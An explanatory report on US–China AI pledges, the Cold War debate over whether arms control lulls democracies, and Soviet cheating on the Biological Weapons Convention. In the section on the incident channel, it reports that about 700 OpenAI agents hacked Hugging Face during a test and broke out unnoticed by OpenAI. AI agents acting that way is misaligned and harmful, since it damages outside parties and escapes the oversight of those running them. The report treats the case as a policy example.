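# Complacency and cheating risks in American and Chinese AI pledges

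## What have Washington and Beijing promised on AI, and why might trusting it be dangerous?

Since November 2023, the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have exchanged a handful of promises about the technology. The promises cover talks between officials, human control over nuclear weapons and other military force, and a direct line for warning each other of serious accidents. None is legally binding, and neither government can fully check whether the other is keeping its word. Critics in Washington fear a repeat of what happened during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a large arsenal of them.

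A *pledge* is a political promise by a government or company that has no legal force, while a *treaty* is a binding promise between states. Everything Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far is at most a pledge, and some of it is only an agreement to meet. *Defection* means breaking a pledge or treaty, openly or in secret, while the other side keeps it. *Verification* is any means of checking that the other side is keeping its word, from on-site inspectors to spies and satellites.

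### The pledges and their status

| When and where | What the two sides agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | To hold government talks on AI | Written, in separate statements |
| May 2024, Geneva | No new pledge; officials held the talks | A meeting |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in separate statements |
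| May 2026, Beijing | To open a government dialogue on AI | Officials' statements afterwards; nothing in the US fact sheet |
| September 2026, Washington | A standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Written, in a US fact sheet |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans stay involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" to follow | Spoken accounts by US officials only |

The series began on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at a country house south of San Francisco. The US readout (the official summary of a meeting), archived by the American Presidency Project, says the leaders wanted government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the decision to hold talks in a single sentence of *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The two governments issued no joint text.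 The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compared their statements and found the Chinese one vaguer, because it listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects on which the two countries ought to cooperate.

Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024. Biden later gave this work one sentence, recorded in The White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024), saying that the two countries had brought their experts together to discuss "risks and safety". R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from the free-market think tank, is less flattering. It says Beijing sent foreign ministry diplomats instead of engineers and scientists, which left the two delegations with little of substance to discuss.

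Biden and Xi made the firmest pledge of the series in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. So both governments put the pledge in writing, though in separate documents, and it names a particular act that a machine must not perform alone. According to the same US readout, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but a government could describe almost any conduct that way.

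The next pledge came eighteen months later, when Donald Trump, by then president again, visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the visit's results as Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and a Board of Trade, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the agreement to start an AI dialogue public, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed his remarks on 19 May, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried Guo's statement, so this time the Chinese official record is fuller than the American one.

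Not much followed over the summer. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that the two sides were supposed to meet at least once before Xi's visit in September, but that this now looked "entirely unlikely".

The White House fact sheet on the September summit in Washington, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), names the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its next exchange would take place by November 2026. It also announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (the incident channel). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general, whereas AI researchers use the term for machines that surpass humans.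 The Korea Times took the promised exchange to mean the next meeting of the two presidents, which would make the dialogue less than a standing body of experts.

Nobody has publicly explained in detail what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the obvious recent candidate, in July 2026, some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at the American company OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times. A government cannot pass on a warning that its own companies do not yet have, and the other government might mistake its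 silence for bad faith.

Bessent gave somewhat more detail about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These were American expectations, stated before the meeting.

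Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording shifted during the interview from "any" military decision to "major" actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In the Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is a broader aim than the rule for armed forces that Bessent described.

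The two governments issued no written text for the military AI pledge, though they released a declaration on nuclear war that same day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that they joined Russia's Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It is not publicly known why the AI pledge got no similar text. Officials may have run out of time, or the two sides may have agreed less closely than Bessent suggested. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to settle which operations count as major.

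Trump himself announced on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be introduced or how they would be applied, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The remark is notable mainly because Trump had previously argued that rules on AI would help China. The two are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's expected agenda for that meeting covered tariff cuts and the fate of a tariff truce, but no AI agreement.

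### How a kept promise could do harm

The case against trusting these pledges is a chain of four claims:

1. The pledge lowers one side's guard.
2. The other side breaks it.
3. The breach stays hidden for a long time.
4. The gain from the breach is large enough to matter.

Each step can be true or false separately, and the full danger needs all four. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. The whole chain then has about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90 percent a step, the chance is about 66 percent. A reader can therefore find every step plausible but the whole chain unlikely, and may still worry because the loss at the end could be enormous.

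The steps also influence one another, which is why the 70 percent has to be a conditional figure. A government that expects to stay undetected has more reason to cheat, so the third step affects the second. A government that has relaxed its watch will take longer to notice cheating, so the first step affects the third. Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results would probably give too low a number.

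R Street makes the best-known recent version of the argument, and it distinguishes two ways an agreement can fail. The first is open exit. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the tonnage of their battleships, and for about a decade they designed their fleets around the limits. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without restriction, which left the other members with navies organised around rules their rival no longer accepted. The second is hidden defection. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built a weapons programme. R Street judges this outcome worse because the countries that complied had no warning.

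The commentary attributes both failures to the difficulty of verification and how little a defector stands to lose. This is plausible for the biological case. It fits the naval case poorly, since Japan announced that it was leaving, and R Street itself cites tonnage as something inspectors can count, with no equivalent in AI. By R Street's account, the other navies suffered because redesigning and rebuilding a fleet takes time. Open exit thus does its damage without the third step of the chain. The defector's head start is then just the response time, which the other side needs to make up for the breach once it knows. If the defection is hidden, the head start also includes the detection time, from the start of the breach to its discovery. AI pledges could fail in either way, and better spy satellites would help only against hidden defection.

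On AI itself, R Street claims that counting a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) reveals little about what the model can do, and that a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same from outside as one that broke it. If so, the third step is close to certain for any limit on AI capabilities. The claim is less obviously right for limits on physical things such as data centres or chips, which the commentary does not discuss.

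R Street does not object to talks, however. It compares a US–China dialogue to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it approves of voluntary norms, crisis channels and efforts to reach a consensus on AI in military systems. That list covers nearly everything in the table above, including the incident channel and, in spirit at least, the Shenzhen pledge. R Street fears that talks will drift into enforceable limits on American companies. It also complains that the Treasury, which leads for the American side, should not be setting technical norms for AI and may be tempted by anything that looks like a summit result. Trump's "joint guardrails" are the first item that could become the kind of limit R Street fears, though nobody outside the two governments can yet say whether they will.

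The best-known official statement of the objection came from David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI. On Fox News in September 2026, he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when Washington could check what Moscow was doing. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He also warned against handing "the whole ball game" to China. The Los Angeles Times reported that other top administration officials also doubted whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement.

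David Sacks was responding to a proposal that the two countries slow the development of the most advanced AI together. His point is strong against that proposal, because a side that slowed down alone would give up something valuable every month. It is much weaker against a telephone line between the two countries. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two leaders did not need a formal agreement and that it would be enough for them to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Such an acknowledgement needs neither trust nor verification, because it contains no commitment that either side could break.

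David Sacks's case also contains a tension. He said China had "already rejected" slowing down, but a state that planned to lull its rival and cheat would do better to sign, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. Beijing's open refusal is some evidence that it is not following that strategy, at least for now. It does not show what Beijing would do if offered a more attractive agreement.

Nothing agreed so far forbids either country from training models or buying chips, so the pledges could make a government complacent only by changing its attitude. There is little sign of that in Washington. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. After the meeting, in the interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous"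 Chinese models. This evidence covers only a few weeks under one administration, and any complacency may take years to set in.

The fourth step depends on whether one believes a lead in AI would last. The Los Angeles Times describes a common view among researchers and in the industry that the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. If so, even a few months of undetected cheating could decide the contest. If leads turn out to be short and advances easy to copy, the same cheating would harm the honest side much less.

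### The view from Beijing

Most of this argument also applies from China's side. Chinese officials have at least as much reason to ask what would happen if they held back and the Americans did not. Trump has said repeatedly that whoever wins AI "wins". The American executives who call for cooperation also call for keeping China behind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that pacing AI development worldwide would require working with Beijing, and in the same essay urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to the best chips. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press. A suspicious reader in Beijing could see an American offer to slow down together as a way to preserve America's lead.

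China may find it harder to conceal cheating in one respect. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning that the companies keep their design secret, while Chinese firms have mostly pursued models that they publish for others to use. Outsiders can therefore examine much more of what Chinese companies release. If a runaway lead is possible at all, the country that is already ahead is also better placed to get one by cheating. The same Los Angeles Times article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use their most sophisticated models to train the next generation.

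Beijing also worries, more than Washington does, that the other government may be unable to make its companies keep a promise. In the United States, private companies build the frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a promise by the president is worth little unless he can make the companies follow it. Shortly before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media said in a post quoted by the Associated Press that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own model companies. Trump was then resisting calls to regulate those companies more strictly, arguing that regulation would let China overtake them.

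## Did arms control make the West complacent during the Cold War?

Long before AI, American critics argued against one nuclear agreement with Moscow after another on the grounds that the side that kept it would relax its defences or its watchfulness. This is usually called the *lulling effect*. Other scholars have argued for a *stimulating effect*, in which an agreement leads a country to spend more on whatever the agreement still allows. Cold War budgets, weapons programmes and nuclear tests provide a rough check on both claims.

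### The case for the lulling effect

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space but allowed them underground. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, collected the objections to it in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Lewis Strauss, formerly of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that people who abhor war are drawn to anything labelled peace, and that such a pact too often "turns out to be a first step on the path to disaster". Robert Strausz-Hupé, a strategist who wanted to free Eastern Europe from Soviet control, saw one of the greatest dangers in the "psychological atmosphere" around the treaty, the feeling that the Cold War was easing step by step. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "fear of a euphoria in the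 West", which they thought would eventually make the United States and its allies less vigilant and less willing to pay for their defence.

Richard Perle, an official in Ronald Reagan's Pentagon, made the argument most bluntly in a February 1983 newspaper interview, reproduced in *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control* (Lewis, 2009). Perle said that democracies will make no sacrifices for their security "in the absence of a sense of danger", and that every impression of cooperation with the Soviets weakens that sense. By this reasoning, a perfectly verified treaty is as dangerous as an unverifiable one, and friendly talks are nearly as dangerous. Lewis notes that another official, Bob Joseph, later used the same argument against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, so the fear of complacency became a reason to oppose better checks on cheating.

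Norman Podhoretz, a conservative editor, cited the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s when Reagan was considering cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. He expected the new treaties to produce "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", as he thought the old ones had.

Complacency can mean several things, and a country can suffer from one without the others. Voters may feel safer and stop supporting defence budgets, which is what Perle and Taylor had in mind. Analysts may read intelligence wishfully because they expect a treaty partner to behave as they would. Officials may see a violation but hesitate to accuse the other side, since that would mean admitting that their own agreement had failed. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, puts most weight on the last two. Her study comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute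 that has persistently criticised arms control. She argues that no government wants to tell voters they have become less safe while it was in office, so governments play down violations, and people who keep raising them get a reputation as alarmists.

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, answered the critics in 1972 while asking Congress to support the agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). These froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side and banned nationwide missile defences. According to Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger told a White House briefing that the deepest question was "not whether we can trust the Soviets, but whether we can trust ourselves". He thought it unreasonable to keep up tension just to get the country to pay for programmes it needed for its survival anyway. This is a good answer to Perle's general principle,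 though Kissinger was defending agreements he had helped to negotiate. It also doesn't settle whether Congress would keep paying once the tension eased.

### Testing and spending after the treaties

The United States tested nuclear weapons more often after it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The Joint Chiefs had asked for a set of safeguards, and more than 700 underground tests followed. Scoville (1977) complained that both superpowers had only moved their tests underground and tested at a higher rate than before the treaty. He thought President John F. Kennedy had to allow this to win wide political support.

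The Kennedy administration also sold the test ban treaty to hawks as a way to stay ahead. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate the ban could increase America's nuclear superiority, because Americans were better at underground testing. He privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty. Any public euphoria about the treaty didn't weaken the test programme.

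This record is imperfect evidence against the critics, however. The tests multiplied partly because Taylor and others had warned about complacency and demanded something in return, so their warning may have helped prevent it. A democracy can evidently sign an agreement and stay alert, but it may not if nobody with the power to block the agreement insists on vigilance.

SALT I is a harder case, because American defence spending did fall in those years. It peaked at roughly 9 percent of the economy in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, then fell to about 6.5 percent by 1972 and a little under 5 percent in the late 1970s. More than half of the decline therefore came before Nixon signed SALT I, while American troops were leaving Vietnam. The withdrawal was complete by the spring of 1973, and the share fell by somewhat over one percentage point after that. The lulling effect could explain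 at most about that final drop, which inflation, a growing economy and a public tired of war might also explain.

Nuclear weapons provide a cleaner test, since they were not being used in Vietnam. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg 2021), another critical study from the National Institute, accepts that arms control agreements did not reduce military spending. It says the Nixon and Carter administrations presented SALT I and SALT II as good for American security only if the country also carried out key modernisation programmes. William Van Cleave, a former member of the American SALT delegation, complained to Congress in 1972 of an "apparent inconsistency" in praising agreements that had to be accompanied by so much new weaponry. He may have been right, but governments that modernise their weapons while signing arms control agreements are not complacent.

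Three years later Paul Doty of Harvard, whom Trachtenberg quotes, wrote that putting more warheads on each missile had become the "major occupation" of both nuclear establishments. SALT I had limited launchers but not warheads. *Arms Control and German Fears*, a 1987 book review in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a Harvard scholar called this the "balloon theory" of arms control, in which an arms race squeezed in one place pops out in another. Cameron explains that American governments were glad to let this happen because new weapons convinced some sceptical hawks at home that the country could still defend its interests, and reassured nervous allies.

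Missile defence is the programme that best fits the argument that arms control lulled the West. The United States scaled down its defences and eventually ended their deployment, although the treaty banned only a nationwide system. Critics can fairly say that the country did less than the treaty allowed. But it could equally have judged that a small defence was no use against a growing number of warheads and deliberately saved the money.

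*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) collects case studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned. They cover the test ban, SALT I, SALT II, and efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons and stop the spread of nuclear arms. Sean Lynn-Jones contributed a study of arms control's lulling and stimulating effects. Foreign Affairs rejected the claim, on the book's evidence, that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence, writing "quite the contrary".

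An arms control agency had an obvious interest in that answer, but the contributors were not enthusiastic about arms control. Their reviewer took from their work a series of disappointments, and the chapter on SALT II found severe limits only on weapons that neither side really wanted or that had not been tested. The finding also agrees with the concession by Trachtenberg, who had good reason to report a fall in spending if he had found one.

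Part of the explanation is that the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. *Ratification Premium* compares how four presidents fared with arms treaties, and argues that doves can get their agreements approved but must make more concessions to win the votes. Barack Obama, for example, had to promise to renew the whole American nuclear force before the Senate approved the New START treaty with Russia in 2010. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, concedes that negotiations are often used to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. He also describes the first Bush administration resisting large cuts to NATO's forces until a treaty requiring large Soviet cuts was complete, so the prospect of an agreement was delaying Western cuts.

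### Wishful analysts and silent officials

Spending figures don't show whether governments misread their intelligence or kept quiet about violations. The National Institute's best example of misreading is again missile defence. American supporters of the 1972 treaty expected Moscow to slow its missile programme once the United States gave up nationwide defences, but Moscow sped it up. That was a serious error, and Dodge is right that it came from assuming the Soviets shared American ideas about stability. But they made that forecast before the signing, and the treaty did not stop Americans from noticing that it was wrong. By 1975, Doty was writing publicly about the growth in warheads.

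An agreement can also leave a country knowing less about its rival, even if it is paying full attention. The Los Angeles Times review points out that once tests moved underground, each side found it harder to know what the other was testing.

The Reagan administration is a weak test of Dodge's claim that leaders keep quiet about violations of agreements on which they have staked their reputations, because Reagan was mostly policing agreements that his predecessors had signed. His administration seems to have accused the Soviets too freely. It alleged seven violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, which adds that a 1988 study found all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or out of date. Joe Biden is a better test, since he extended New START and Dodge portrays him as placing too much faith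 in arms control. In June 2023 his State Department published a list of countermeasures against Russian violations of the treaty, which Dodge herself cites. But that is one case, and it came after Russia had invaded Ukraine, when Biden had little goodwill with Moscow left to lose.

### Who shrank the navies after 1922?

The older precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty, gives the critics more support. The treaty, which R Street cited as an example of open exit, limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Britain and America then let their fleets fall below what the naval treaties allowed. Whether the treaty caused this matters because critics of nuclear arms control relied heavily on examples from these years (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

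Budget pressures were already limiting navies before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, points out that Britain told its armed forces in 1919 to assume the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and Parliament cut the navy severely on that basis. Congress wanted a balanced budget and hoped to placate a strong peace movement. Even the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought his own building plan was unaffordable and said he wanted to scrap it when he got the chance. Costlow also works for the National Institute, which gives some weight to his conclusion that the treaty mostly ratified decisions already made.

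But he also finds a treaty effect, though a different one from Perle's. In Britain, politicians were looking forward to further naval reductions, which made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask for more aircraft carriers. In the United States, Congress hesitated through the 1920s and 1930s to pay for new or modernised ships that the next treaty might limit or scrap. Members of Congress who expected another agreement could see the money as wasted whether or not they felt safe.

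The London Naval Treaty of 1930 explains some of the shortfall. Under it, the powers agreed not to replace ageing battleships between 1931 and 1936, so the absence of new battleships in those years was not a sign of complacency. The Depression was also squeezing budgets. But according to Arms Control Wonk, the United States reacted slowly after Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, even though Japan had to give two years' notice. Henry Stimson, later Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of war, nevertheless rejected the idea that the treaties had lulled the country.

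The 1922 treaty also stimulated building, though mostly outside the United States. Japan and Britain put their effort into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and Japan came to lead the world in heavy cruisers. American building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper from September 1941, which argued that American preparations would soon surpass Japan's naval power, so Japan should fight before it lost the chance. He concludes that arms control contributed significantly to the failure to deter Japan, though it was not the direct cause.

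Hoffman (1991), in *Naval Arms Control Wins*, argues that these treaties largely benefited the United States. The two views can be reconciled. Japan's admirals said in 1921 that they could not match American shipyards in an open race, so the treaty restrained the country that could build more. But it also held Japan to a lower ratio than its navy wanted. Much of the later harm to the United States came from its failure to build ships the treaties still allowed. Budgets probably explain most of the British and American shortfall in the 1920s, and hopes for the next treaty explain a smaller share that mattered more as Japan rearmed.

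### Did Moscow gain more?

More broadly, the National Institute charges that arms control helped the Soviet Union more than the United States. By Trachtenberg's figures, Soviet strategic nuclear weapons reportedly rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, and unofficial estimates put the total stockpile at more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, up from roughly 15,000. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* had argued during the Cold War that Moscow rejected nuclear parity as a goal and used the negotiations to block American programmes.

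All of this could have happened without Western complacency. A country can accept a bad treaty while alert to the risks, and much of the Soviet growth was in warheads, which SALT I did not count and which the Americans were multiplying too. It is also unclear how many weapons Moscow would have built with no agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* accepts that the Soviet Union expanded some forces while seeking limits on American ones, but says that budgets, technical constraints and domestic politics also led it to negotiate. It is normal for countries to seek an advantage through arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives the example of the naval ratio that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan.

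The charge of complacency has more force after the Cold War, when the United States cut its nuclear stockpile by more than 75 percent and put off replacing ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. The collapse of the Soviet Union is the obvious cause of most of this. Dodge's strongest example is nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in the 1990s and has kept to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though the Senate voted it down. By her account, the country has since lost much of its skill in designing and producing warheads, while Russia and China did not observe similar limits. In this case a non-binding promise changed what one side could do, and the United States made it without the bargaining over new weapons that usually won the Senate's consent.

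### Carrying the effect over to AI

In Perle's account, arms control makes taxpayers feel safer, their representatives cut the defence budget, and the weapons don't get built. But private companies fund most frontier model development in the United States, and they do it to beat one another and to make money. Voters who feel reassured by the Shenzhen meeting don't reduce that spending. A pledge would slow it only if the government turned the pledge into rules for companies, or if investors expected that to happen soon. The second possibility deserves more attention, because Congress reasoned the same way about warships between the wars. Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" could have this effect if investors took it to mean limits on the size or use of models, but he has so far given few details.

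Complacency could more easily affect the work that companies won't do for the government. Spying on Chinese laboratories, enforcing export controls and independently testing Chinese models all depend on public money and official attention, and a government that thought the danger was passing could neglect them without any visible fall in AI investment. Dodge's worry about silent officials applies almost unchanged to AI, because it depends on how much credit leaders have claimed for an agreement, not on who builds the technology. She recommends attaching a "red team" to every negotiation to look for wishful thinking, and giving agreements less prominence, which is the opposite of what presidents do when they announce AI pledges at summits.

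The AI pledges also lack the Senate bargaining that most often kept Washington alert during the Cold War. None of them is a treaty, so none has gone to the Senate, and no general or senator has been able to demand better intelligence or more testing in exchange for supporting ratification. The pledges could still have a stimulating effect if officials demanded these things on their own, but the Cold War cases give little reason to expect that automatically.

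Perle's argument hardly applies to China, whose leaders need not persuade voters to pay for defence. The naval precedent suggests a different danger there. On the day Japan accepted the lower ratio, a senior officer, Katō Kanji, reportedly shouted in tears that war with America had begun, and Japan came to base its defence policy on the belief that such a war was inevitable. If Beijing accepted an AI agreement that it believed locked in America's lead, the Chinese officials who had opposed it might become angrier and more determined to catch up.

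## What did the Soviet Union gain by cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes. The Soviet Union signed it and then, until the end of the Cold War, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. To critics of AI pledges, the case seems to contain all four steps of their argument: the West disarmed, the Soviet Union cheated, nobody could prove it for years, and the weapons were terrible.

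It is beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union cheated and long concealed it. The other two steps in the argument are weaker than critics suggest. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, and it is hard to identify anything the Soviet Union gained from its programme in peacetime.

### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The main account is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Because the Russian archives are closed, it relies heavily on interviews with about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, few of whom knew what the leadership was thinking. There is therefore good evidence of what the programme did, but much weaker evidence of why the leadership pursued it.

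Moscow had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort was achieving so little that the military reportedly considered ending it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for reviving it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology had fallen far behind during the decades when the state suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the genetic engineering emerging in the West, and he saw that the armed forces were most likely to provide it. He supposedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas notes that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several former colleagues said that Ovchinnikov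 had no personal interest in weapons.

In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the convention the following April, so it had decided to cheat before it signed, and the treaty was not the reason it had a programme.

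The treaty did affect how Moscow organised the work. In April 1974 the government created Biopreparat, which was nominally a civilian body within the microbiological industry but reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the weapons programme. Biopreparat had research institutes, design bureaus and factories. Some of the factories made commercial products but could switch to weapons on command, an arrangement Soviet planners had used since the 1950s. The cover story worked partly because much of it was true. By the late 1980s, Biopreparat controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics.

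Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people by one count. Leitenberg and Zilinskas estimate that the whole programme, which also involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, employed 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were plants that were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Much of the breach was therefore spare production capacity, which is harder to recognise than a stockpile.

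The scientists' main task was to use genetic engineering to produce germs better suited to war than natural ones. The General Staff hoped to surprise its enemies with weapons they did not know about and could not defend against. Zilinskas explains that officials classified the work more highly than the nuclear programme because the convention was about to make it illegal.

### Fourteen years to proof

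In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential district. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

Western governments suspected that the Soviets were cheating. In an undated paper, the Defense Intelligence Agency said the accident had raised concern about anthrax work beyond what the convention allows, and concluded that the Soviets had developed and produced biological weapons. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of violating the convention. The charge was correct, but it appeared in lists of alleged violations that a 1988 study largely dismissed, so sceptics could discount it too.

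The underlying intelligence was also poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who judged the intelligence "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. Satellites helped little because weapons and vaccine laboratories look much the same from above.

Proof came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the network's size and purpose. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme was much larger than Western governments had suspected.

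The detection time depends on which dates one chooses:

| Counting from | To the Sverdlovsk outbreak, April 1979 | To Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | To Russia's admission, early 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, April 1972 | 7 years | 17½ years | almost 20 years |
| Entry into force, March 1975 | 4 years | 14½ years | about 17 years |

The best single figure for the Soviet Union's gain is 14½ years, the time between the treaty becoming binding and the first detailed evidence from inside the weapons programme. But a government can start protecting itself before it has proof. For decisions about vaccines, protective equipment or more spying, the relevant figure is the four years before the Sverdlovsk outbreak gave Washington a strong reason for suspicion. The longer figure matters more for decisions that require convincing allies or a sceptical public.

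The breach also continued after Pasechnik's defection provided proof of it. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention biological weapons. According to internal Soviet documents described in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans in January 1990. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the ministry backed down.

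The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter that gave a very selective history of the programme, so officials were misleading their own president as well as foreigners. But Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew the programme existed, and that he repeatedly denied it to Bush and Margaret Thatcher. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

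After long negotiations, British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. They found stripped laboratories and clean production tanks, and their hosts were evasive. The visits deepened the experts' suspicions but did not produce a confession.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and promised to end it. After more defections, Britain and the United States said the programme was continuing, and in September 1992 they got Russia to sign a Trilateral Statement that promised access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Russian negotiators stalled the talks on implementing the statement until the talks collapsed in 1996. Western aid programmes opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir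 Putin, Russia went back to claiming that all the work had been defensive.

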